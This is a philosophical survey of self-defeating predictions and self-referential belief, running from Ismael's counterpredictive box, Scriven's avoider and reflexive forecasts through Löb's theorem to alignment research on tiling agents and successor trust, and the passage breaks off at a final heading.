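Davis's judge cannot send his announcement because of what the prisoner would know after receiving it. A forecast can also fail because of what its subject does after receiving it, even if the subject knows nothing. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one.

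Suppose a box flashes either red or green, and a predictor must answer yes or no to the question "Will the next light be green?" A wire carries the answer to the box, which flashes red after "yes" and green after "no", so either answer is wrong. A correct answer would have to be a fixed point, meaning an answer that the box's response confirms. This box has no fixed point because it always does the opposite of what the predictor says. More information or computing power would not help, because the predictor would still have to give one of these two answers.

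"The next light will be green" is an object-level claim about a light and does not mention itself, but its truth depends on whether the predictor announces it. Ismael brings this closer to self-reference by asking an oracle with a display, "Is the answer that is about to appear on the display 'no'?" If the display shows "yes", the answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong. If it shows "no", the answer is "no", so "yes" would have been right. Ismael thinks the box has the same structure, except that the forecast causes its own failure, and this takes time.

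Alan Turing used a similar trick to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Dorst notes the parallel in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* and adds that computer scientists did not think Turing's result needed further explanation.

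### What the box implies about determinism

A world is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in such a world and could calculate without limit. This intelligence should be able to predict the box, but if it is part of the world and has to send the box its forecast, the forecast will be wrong.

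The box is consistent with determinism, because it is a deterministic machine that a few lines of code can imitate. Anyone who knows which forecast will go in, including the predictor, can predict which light will come on. If the predictor can tell that it is about to announce "green", it can work out that the box will flash red, but it cannot correctly announce that to the box. As Dorst points out, an intelligence outside the world would not have this problem, because the box could not react to its forecasts. So the box refutes only the claim that, in a deterministic world, somebody could correctly announce every event in advance, no matter who or what receives the announcement.

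Philosophers disagree about why a world with such boxes cannot also contain Laplace's intelligence. One suggestion is that nobody can measure anything with perfect accuracy, and that small errors grow over time. Dorst replies that we could build a box that tolerates small errors and let it operate before they have time to grow.

Ismael argues that nobody inside the world can know its complete state. Newton's laws allow an unrecorded body to arrive and change the outcome, however many past events a predictor has recorded. The records therefore imply the outcome only if they are complete, and collecting more records can never establish that they are. Special relativity strengthens the argument, because some of the influences that will reach the box by the time it flashes cannot have reached the predictor yet.

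Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later abandoned. It relies on David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the regularities in the best summary of everything that ever happens. On this view, the box's next flash is one of the facts being summarized, so a predictor cannot be sure of the laws before the flash.

These proposals may explain why Laplace's intelligence cannot exist, but we don't need either to explain why the announcement fails, because the box would falsify it however much the predictor knew. Ismael accepts this and gives a separate explanation. Every route from the past to the flash passes through the forecast, so the predictor would have to predict its own forecast, then revise it in light of that prediction, and so on. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the puzzle has no implications for determinism. That seems right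 if determinism is a claim about what the laws fix and not about what anyone can announce.

### Scriven's avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret does not always stop its subject from defeating it. He imagined a person, the avoider, whose strongest wish is to do something other than what a certain predictor expects. The avoider knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

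Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will choose option A. The avoider can draw the same conclusion, so he knows that the predictor expects A and chooses something else, which makes the forecast false. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either implies a false forecast, and so contains a mistake, or implies no forecast. Even complete and accurate information about the avoider would not yield a prediction of his choice.

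Working out a forecast and then reversing it does not help the predictor, because the avoider can reproduce the reversal too. Lewis and Richardson point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that however many times the predictor reverses the forecast, the avoider duplicates the final version and acts against it.

The avoider could also choose at random among his n options, which would give the predictor a 1 in n chance of guessing correctly. Duplicating the forecast leaves the predictor no chance, so if surprising the predictor is worth u to the avoider, duplication is worth u/n more than choosing at random. But he can defy at most n − 1 predictors who make different forecasts, because he has to choose one of the n options.

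Scriven used an experiment to answer the possible objection that he simply assumed a person can do the opposite of what an omniscient psychologist would predict. Somebody who knows nothing about him guesses whether he will turn his head left or right, and announces the guess. He then turns it the other way. An omniscient psychologist would have made the same forecast with a chance of one half, in which case he has defied that forecast too. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched the psychologist's forecasts is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that he can defy any forecast he hears, as the box can, but no evidence that he can find out a forecast that somebody keeps from him.

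Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem. Just as strengthening a theory still leaves some sentence unprovable, new knowledge about people makes some of their choices predictable but leaves others that an avoider with the same knowledge can keep unpredictable. He did not think his argument refutes determinism, although he believed quantum physics does. He thought that, quantum effects aside, exact laws could still explain the avoider's choice afterwards, and that determinism requires no more than this.

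### Whether both can finish

Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 that a predictor's failure is uninteresting if it fails only because it runs out of time or memory. Scriven's conclusion requires the predictor to have enough computing power to finish its forecast, and the avoider to have enough to duplicate that forecast. But how much each needs depends on how much the other has.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the predictor and the avoider can each predict or duplicate the other only by going through all the other's steps and then taking at least one more. If the avoider can manage 1,000 steps, a predictor with 2,000 can work out that he will run out of steps before he has reproduced the forecast, and can correctly predict what he does next. An avoider with 3,000 steps can reproduce everything this predictor does, but the predictor can no longer go through all his steps and has to guess.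 They cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

"Both can do enough calculation" can therefore mean two things. The first is that for any avoider there could be a predictor who finishes, and for any predictor an avoider who finishes. This is as harmless as saying that for every number there is a larger one. The second, which Scriven needs, is that there could be a predictor and an avoider who both finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they think that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a reason to reject it.

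Scriven might instead imagine an avoider who has no limit and postpones his choice until he has reproduced the forecast. Lewis and Richardson let the avoider's limit be as high as one likes, but they require that he have one. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either of them ever finished, the other could finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever and the avoider never chooses.

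This leaves Scriven's proof valid but changes what follows from it. In a deterministic world, complete information about the avoider does imply his choice. Scriven's argument therefore shows that the avoider cannot work out everything the information implies before he chooses, although Scriven assumed that he could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the reply to an argument about the surprise test, which casts the teacher as the avoider and the students as the predictor and concludes that she must be able to surprise them. If both sides have unlimited powers, the story is inconsistent, like one in which Bill is smarter than everyone else and so is Hillary. The red-and-green box avoids this difficulty because it receives the forecast and only has to reverse it.

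### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

People who forecast elections and prices usually publish their forecasts. If a forecast of a landslide keeps a candidate's supporters at home, the forecaster could publish a lower figure to allow for this. But voters will react to the lower figure too, so the forecaster has to adjust it again, apparently without end.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that this regress need not make a correct forecast impossible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their approach with a function R that represents the public's reaction. If the forecaster publishes the number P, the outcome is R(P), so the forecast is correct when R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of R.

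Suppose that publishing a forecast p for a candidate's share of the vote makes her actual share 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 0.7 would produce a share of 0.42. A forecast of 0.42 would produce 0.532, and a forecast of 0.532 would produce about 0.487. For the forecast to come true, we need

p = 0.7 − 0.4p

so 1.4p = 0.7 and p = 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the candidate gets half the vote. In this example the adjustments also approach 0.5, because each error is only 0.4 times as large as the one before. They do not always settle down. If the reaction is 1 − p, then starting from 0.7 the adjustments alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 for ever, but a forecast of 0.5 is still correct. In Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, the two economists later complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had started from the regress and misunderstood their theorem.

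If voters' reaction to a published forecast is continuous, with no jumps, some forecast will equal the outcome it produces. A share of the vote lies between 0 and 1, so the outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome must therefore equal it at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

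The argument fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose a candidate gets 55 per cent of the vote if the forecast gives her 50 per cent or less, but only 45 per cent if it gives her more, because some of her supporters desert her when a forecast shows her winning. No forecast is then correct, since any forecast up to 50 per cent leads to a result of 55 and any higher one leads to 45. Scriven used an example of this kind against Simon, and thought such a jump quite plausible at 50 per cent, where the predicted winner changes. A correct forecast can still exist despite a jump. If the desertions reduce her vote only to 52 per cent, a forecast of 52 per cent comes true.

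The red-and-green box is an extreme case because it accepts only two forecasts. A box that could respond at random would have a fixed point again. Real elections also have a finite number of voters, so the outcome moves in small steps and there may be no exact fixed point. But if no step is larger than one vote, some forecast will be right to within one vote.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that this requires knowing R, which depends partly on how far people believe the forecast. If they only half believe it, the fixed point is generally different. Scriven adds that Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one, which the voters themselves don't know. A rich voter who obtained this information could spoil the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic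 events*, found that in a market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where a forecast defeats itself, at least one other forecast would be correct.

Some reactions have several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be crowded are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast that everyone will withdraw their money comes true if all the depositors believe it, and so does a forecast that nobody will. A forecaster they trust then chooses the outcome as much as predicts it. In this respect the two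 forecasts resemble the truth-teller, "this sentence is true".

### Models that change their own data

The same problem arises in machine learning. If a bank's model classifies somebody as likely to default, the bank may charge them more interest, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the predicted outcomes. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Retraining a stable model on these data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining.

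In the election example, a forecast of 0.5 is stable, and each retraining corresponds to one of the forecaster's adjustments. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. With squared error, a reaction 0.4 times as large as the change in the forecast is weak enough, but one as large as the change is not, which is why the adjustments for 1 − p never settled.

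A stable model need not be the one with the smallest average error. Suppose that publishing the probability p that a shop will fail makes the actual probability 0.2 + 0.6p, because customers stay away from a shop that they expect to close. The only stable forecast is 0.5, since it matches the probability that it produces. If error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, this forecast has an average error of 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 0 instead, the shop fails with probability 0.2, so the forecast is wrong, but its average error is only 0.2. The error is smaller because the shop's fate is easier to predict when its probability of failure is 0.2 than when it is 0.5.

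### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case taking both gets you $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which argument should decide the choice.

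Their disagreement does not depend on a paradox of self-reference. You know that a forecast about you exists, but you don't know what it is, so you cannot set out to falsify it. You could try to recompute it, like Scriven's avoider, but you might not finish in time. The forecast can be correct whether you take one box or both.

If both boxes are transparent, you can see from the large box what the predictor expected. Your choice can then depend on what you see, which gives four possible policies.

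| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Which forecast would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | take only the large box | "only the large box" |
| take both | take both | "both" |
| take only the large box | take both | either |
| take both | take only the large box | neither |

Someone who follows the last policy behaves like the red-and-green box. A reliable but fallible predictor can be wrong about such a person, but a version of the story with an infallible predictor has to exclude this policy or change the predictor's rule.

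Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if you would take only that box on seeing it full. The forecast is now about what you would do if the box were full, whether or not it is. The predictor correctly forecasts that the defiant person would take both boxes if the large one were full, and so leaves it empty. She sees this and takes only the empty box, so her defiance costs her money and the forecast is still true.

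A choice can be unstable even when the forecast is hidden, because your own decision can be evidence of what the forecast was. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Skyrms in which a psychologist offers you a red box and a blue box. She has put one dollar in the box she expects you to choose and ten dollars in the other, and she is right 90 per cent of the time. If you decide on red, your decision is evidence that the ten dollars are in the blue box. You can then expect $9.10 from blue and $1.90 from red. But if you switch to blue, the same reasoning favours red.

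### Believing that you are wrong

Beliefs can be unstable in the same way. The medieval philosopher John Buridan discussed the sentence "you do not believe this sentence". If you believe it, it is false, and if you do not believe it, it is true. Someone observing you can correctly judge whether it is true, but you cannot.

In this case you are an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on a topic are reliably wrong. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, states the condition for a proposition p as follows:

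you believe p ↔ ¬p

An ordinary Moore sentence satisfies only half of this condition, because it can be false without your believing it. It also matters that the condition covers people who have no opinion about p. Otherwise you could escape by suspending judgement, but here suspending judgement makes p true.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that you cannot rationally believe that you are an anti-expert. For a simple version of the argument, suppose that believing something means being at least 90 per cent confident of it, and that you are coherent and know how confident you are.

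- If you are at least 90 per cent confident of p, you know that you believe it. You are then an anti-expert only if p is false, and you are at most 10 per cent confident of that.
- If you are less than 90 per cent confident of p, you know that you do not believe it. You are then an anti-expert only if p is true, and you are less than 90 per cent confident of that.

Either way, you do not believe that you are an anti-expert about p. Anyone who does believe this about herself must be incoherent or mistaken about her own beliefs. You can still take the possibility seriously. If you are 80 per cent confident of p, you should also be 80 per cent confident that you are an anti-expert about it.

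The argument may seem to ignore the evidence. In an example that Raleigh takes from Earl Conee and David Christensen, a neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. She has watched many successful trials before somebody puts the device on her head. Conee thought she should suspend judgement about whether her brain is in the state. She would then know that she does not believe her brain is in the state, and that if she does not believe this, her brain is in the state. But she would refrain from concluding that it is.

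Sorensen objected in 1987 that a rational person cannot ignore such an obvious inference. He thought the neurologist should instead refuse to believe that the device works on her, however many trials she has seen. Jeffrey had similarly suggested in 1983 that anyone who seems to face an unstable choice should reassess her beliefs and desires. Since any evidence for anti-expertise might be misleading, it can always be more reasonable to doubt the evidence than to accept a position that nobody can hold consistently.

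Raleigh objects that some cases do not depend on evidence. Suppose Selma considers the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in her mind, including the thought itself if she accepts it. Let M be the state she would be in if she added this one belief to her present state. If she forms the belief, she is in M, so her belief that she is not in M is false. If she does not form it, she is not in M, so what she would have believed is true. She can work this out by reflection, so she has no device or track record to distrust.

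Selma could change her mental state, perhaps by learning an unrelated fact, and then correctly believe that she is not in M. But her new state gives rise to another proposition with the same property. Raleigh compares this with Gödel's theorem, as Scriven did with his avoider.

Buridan's sentence does not depend on evidence either. Raleigh prefers his own example because philosophers can doubt whether "I do not believe that this sentence is true" expresses anything a person could believe, as they do with the liar sentence. This doubt is weaker for Buridan's wording if believing a sentence just means accepting it, since an observer could check whether you accept it.

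Raleigh directs his objection at Sorensen and Jeffrey, but it also affects Egan and Elga's conclusion. They argue that a coherent person who knows her own beliefs cannot believe that she is an anti-expert, but Selma seems able to prove that she is one. If she refuses to believe the proof's conclusion, she ignores an obvious inference, which is what Sorensen criticised in Conee's advice.

However, Selma can be in M only if she adds exactly one belief to her present state. If she reaches the belief "I am not in M" by reasoning, she will probably also acquire memories of the reasoning and beliefs about its steps. She would then be in a different state, so her belief would be true. Raleigh would answer that a new unstable proposition has replaced the old one, but Selma would have to reason about that one too, which would change her state again.

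## An agent that must trust its own proofs

Selma gets into difficulty because she can reason about her own beliefs. The logician Raymond Smullyan worked out how much of this ability a reasoner needs before the difficulties start. In *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) and a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided*, he ranked types of imaginary reasoners by how much they know about their own reasoning. Each type has all the abilities of the types before it. Let Bp mean that the reasoner believes p at some time.

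- Type 1 believes every truth of elementary logic, and if he believes both p and p → q, he believes q.
- Type 2 also knows this about himself. He believes "if I believe p and I believe p → q, then I will believe q".
- Type 3 also notices his own beliefs. If he believes p, he believes that he believes p. Smullyan calls such a reasoner normal.
- Type 4 also knows that he is normal. He believes "if I believe p, then I will believe that I believe p".

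Smullyan sends these reasoners to an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native says to one of them, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k means that the native is a knight, a reasoner who accepts the rules of the island believes

k ↔ ¬Bk

This has the form of the Gödel sentence, with belief in place of provability. Suppose the reasoner is normal and consistent. If he believed k, he would believe that he believed it. But he would also infer from k and the rules that he did not believe it, which would make him inconsistent. So he never believes that the native is a knight. Suppose he is also stable, in Smullyan's sense that he believes that he believes something only if he does believe it. If he believed that the native was a knave, he would infer that the native's statement was false, and hence that he believed k. By stability he would then believe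 k, and he would again be inconsistent. So he never decides whether the native is a knight or a knave. If the rules of the island really hold, the native is a knight, because what he said is true.

Now suppose a type 4 reasoner is sure of his own consistency. He can follow the argument of the last paragraph himself.

1. "If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe that I believe it." He knows that he is normal.
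2. "I will then also believe that I do not believe it, because that follows from his being a knight." He knows that he draws consequences.
3. "That would make me inconsistent. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight."
4. "But that is just what he said, so he is a knight."

In line 4 he comes to believe k. Being normal, he notices this, and from k he infers that he does not believe k, so he is inconsistent. A type 4 reasoner without confidence in his own consistency can hear the same remark and stay consistent. His consistency is therefore like one of Sorensen's blindspots, since it can be a fact but he cannot believe it without making it false. The first reasoner's confidence also makes the native a knave, because an inconsistent type 1 reasoner believes everything, including that the native is a knight, and this makes the native's statement false.

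### Löb's theorem

In the 1950s Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that states its own provability, H ↔ □H. It resembles the truth-teller, so one might expect its truth value to be just as unsettled, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that H is provable, and so true. His theorem covers every sentence A of a theory T that contains arithmetic:

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

For Henkin's sentence, half of the equivalence is □H → H, so T proves H.

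The proof needs three facts about provability.

- Condition 1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Condition 2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Condition 3: T proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 corresponds to a reasoner being normal, condition 2 to what type 2 adds, and condition 3 to what type 4 adds. Smullyan drew this parallel, which lets us think of T as a type 4 reasoner whose beliefs are its theorems.

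Now assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C with

C ↔ (□C → A)

1. C → (□C → A). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(C → (□C → A)), by condition 1.
3. □C → (□□C → □A), from line 2 by using condition 2 twice.
4. □C → □□C, by condition 3.
5. □C → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □C → A, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. C, from line 6 by the other half of the equivalence.
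8. □C, by condition 1.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

C is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Its counterpart on the island is a native's statement, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then Santa Claus exists." Most type 4 reasoners can hear this without being led to believe in Santa Claus. But one who already believes "if I ever believe in Santa Claus, then he exists" will follow the nine lines and conclude that Santa Claus exists.

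The second incompleteness theorem follows at once. Let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □A → A amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T proves that 0 = 1. So T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem is more surprising than this special case. If T is sound, every sentence of the form □A → A is true. Yet T proves such a sentence only when it proves A itself, which makes the sentence redundant. For example, if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, it also cannot prove that if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when he already believes p, and Löb's theorem shows that T is modest in this sense.

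### A successor that follows the same rule

Suppose an engineer programs a machine to take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The machine can rewrite its own program or build other machines. Building a machine is also an action, so it requires a proof of safety too, and its safety depends on everything the new machine will do.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether such a machine could approve a successor with the same rule. They called an agent a tiling agent if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One would expect approval to be easy, since the successor is no less careful than the original. The agent would argue as follows about any act b.

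1. If the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's program.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the successor does b, then b is safe.

Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for T, the theory in which the agent has to find its proof. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a given act only if it also proves that the act is safe. If T proved line 2 for every act, it would therefore prove that every act is safe, including blowing up the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

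The obstacle would hardly matter if the agent knew what its successor would do. Given a list of ten acts, it could look for a separate proof that each was safe. But a successor is most useful when it faces situations the agent has not foreseen or finds solutions the agent could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor whose particular acts it cannot predict. They named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

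Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked out a precise version. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that its expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of the default. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the component. The designers can argue that the agent takes either the default or an action that T proves is at least as good, so if T proves only truths, the agent's choice never has lower expected utility than the default.

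This agent could try to justify rewriting itself into a new version of the same design by repeating the designers' argument. That argument relies on the belief that T proves only truths, which the designers held from outside T but the agent has to prove in T. By Löb's theorem again, T could prove this only if it also proved that every possible action of the new version is at least as good as its new default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

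The problem also affects agents that do not want to change, because in this model an agent that leaves its program alone is choosing its next-step self as its successor. Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence, but the agent never has to consider one. "This act is safe" is an ordinary object-level claim. The self-reference comes from using T to judge whether T can be relied on.

An engineer could avoid all this by changing what the agent has to prove. The agent could prove only that its successor will never act without a proof in T and will hold its own successors to the same rule, rather than that the successor's acts will be safe. Line 1 already establishes most of this. People who trust T would be satisfied with such a machine, but the machine could not justify why its rule matters. It would have to reject a successor that used a better theory or a different safeguard, however safe,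 because it could not compare the safety of the two approaches.

### Putting off the button

The missing trust cannot be consistently added as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but this theory is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that shows the bad consequences without formal logic.

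An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or it can do nothing, then run the same program and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so there is no harm in waiting. The agent waits, but at the next step it is in the same position, so it waits again, and it never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

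Like Yablo's queue of sentences, the example has no loop, because each version of the agent relies only on a later one. In Kripke's terms, the claim that the button will get pressed is ungrounded, because following it from one version to the next never leads to an actual pressing. A deadline would ground the claim, because the last version would have to press the button and the earlier ones could correctly rely on it to do so.

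An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it takes the default action, which here is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. A repair that lets the agent trust its successors more must avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Trust that runs out

The simplest repair uses a different theory for each generation. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true. Line 2 of its argument now concerns T₆, so Löb's theorem does not apply, and the agent can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₆. This successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven generations the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor in this way.

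Anderson's levels of knowledge have the same structure, with each level certifying only the one below it. This was awkward for knowledge but not a serious problem, because people can always move up a level, whereas an agent that hands over to a successor can only move down. Starting with a theory that contains all the Tₙ does not help much. The first successor could use T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ or any other theory in the series, but each later successor would need a lower-numbered theory, so they would still run out after finitely many steps.

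Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is odd for a method of self-improvement. Fallenstein and Soares note that the same limit would apply to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that doing so is better than carrying on. The machine could approve rewrites only into successors with weaker theories.

The Gödel machine has a further problem in proving that a rewrite is better, because it has to prove something about how well it would do if it remained a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, and the machine might by luck accept a proof for the best possible policy. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite would be an improvement.

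### Goals that can fail only at a definite time

Another repair limits the kinds of claims on which the agent must trust its successor. In 2013, Fallenstein constructed an endless series of theories that prove only truths. Each theory can prove that the next one is right whenever it proves a claim of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", provided that a program can check the claim for each particular t. An example is "the machine has not destroyed the world by time t", at least if a program can calculate what happens in the machine's environment. An agent can use these theories one after another without reaching a last one.

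If a claim of this form is false, it fails at some definite time. But however long we wait, "Somebody will press the button" may still come true. The repair does not let the agent trust its successors about such claims, so the agent cannot make the argument for waiting. The drawback is that an agent whose goal is to get something done eventually, with no deadline, cannot approve a successor on these grounds.

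The restriction is less severe than it looks, because Fallenstein and Soares can put many ordinary goals into the required form. Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite. "The new policy is at least as good as the default" does not mention a time at which it could fail. But it is true exactly when, for any two times s and t, what the new policy earns up to s, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least what the default earns up to t. A program can check this inequality for each pair of times. Because later rewards count for less, putting off the button also reduces the agent's total reward, if the reward comes when the button is pressed.

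This is the most successful repair within formal logic, but it does not let an agent trust its own theory. Each agent can certify its successor because its theory proves the successor's theory consistent. The second incompleteness theorem implies that the later theory cannot prove the earlier one consistent, so no agent can check that its predecessor was right to build it.

A more radical option is to change the logic. In paraconsistent logic, a sentence can be both true and false without every other sentence following from it. *Tiling Agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses such a logic to give an agent a version of schema T for its own language. The agent can then show that it could prove anything its successor proves. But it might also prove both that an act achieves its goal and that the act does not, so the proposal also requires that the claim of success be true and not also false.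 The post presents its solutions as preliminary.

### Reasoners who do not notice all their beliefs

The type 4 reasoner on the island got into trouble because of a combination of abilities, so removing one of them could make him safe. Ahrenbach (2024) takes this approach in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. He argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which "knows" and "believes" are operators, should allow self-referential sentences because people can reason about such sentences.

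With that addition, the most common logic of belief fails. Its believers draw all consequences of their beliefs and always notice what they believe, which is enough for Löb's theorem to apply. They also believe the logic's axioms, one of which says that they never believe a contradiction. They therefore believe that they are consistent, and Löb's theorem implies that they believe a contradiction, contrary to the axiom. The problem is worse in the usual logics of knowledge. Agents in these logics know that whatever they know is true, so Löb's theorem implies that they know every sentence.

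Ahrenbach keeps the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but drops the principle that agents always notice what they believe or know. He replaces it with the weaker condition that agents believe something only if they do not believe that they fail to know it. In a still weaker version, they believe it only if they do not know that they fail to know it. Löb's theorem does not follow in the resulting logics, which he calls Löb-safe. He thinks these logics also describe people better, since people often do not know whether they know something.

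The repair works against the paradoxes of belief told so far, because the argument about the sentence "she does not believe this sentence" also required her to notice her own beliefs. It is not enough for knowledge. Ahrenbach's logics still contain factivity and the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, and Montague's argument needs only these two principles once a language has self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach wants to allow such sentences, so his logics of knowledge avoid Löb's theorem but not this older contradiction. Donald Perlis had warned in *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) that operators lose their apparent advantage over predicates once a language can express self-reference.

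Even without this contradiction, it is unclear how these logics would help an agent approve a successor. The agent knows that whatever its successor knows is true, so it could safely approve a successor that acted only on knowledge. But if the successor cannot always tell whether it knows something, it cannot reliably act only on knowledge. The agent would need to trust what the successor believes, and Ahrenbach's logics do not provide that trust.

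### Approval by expected value

Recent work gives up proof as the standard for action. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility will not modify their successors. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, the first does not prefer to modify the second. The two can be the same agent at different times.

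Agents can fail to tile for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just costs you $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Such an agent pays without having to rewrite itself.

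In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. The proof is that any plan that includes a self-modification is worth the same as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision.

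In the other version, the agent works out each response when it is needed, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose you ask such an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and tell it each time whether this is the first or second request. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. An agent in this position would have a reason to rewrite its other choice, so a proof that it has no such reason must assume that such problems do not arise.

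The main theorem makes that assumption and some others. A self-modification can change only one response, and it cannot trigger further modifications. The agent knows the rule it will use to decide later but not which act the rule will select, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available. Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

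Like the soundness schema for agents that rely on proofs, this assumption states that later reasoning will be right. It is an improvement because nothing like Löb's theorem turns it directly into a contradiction. But the theorem that relies on the assumption also needs an agent that can estimate its own future estimates, and Demski and colleagues do not construct one. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and doubt that even an improved version would be realistic.

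### Whether it matters for systems that do not use proofs

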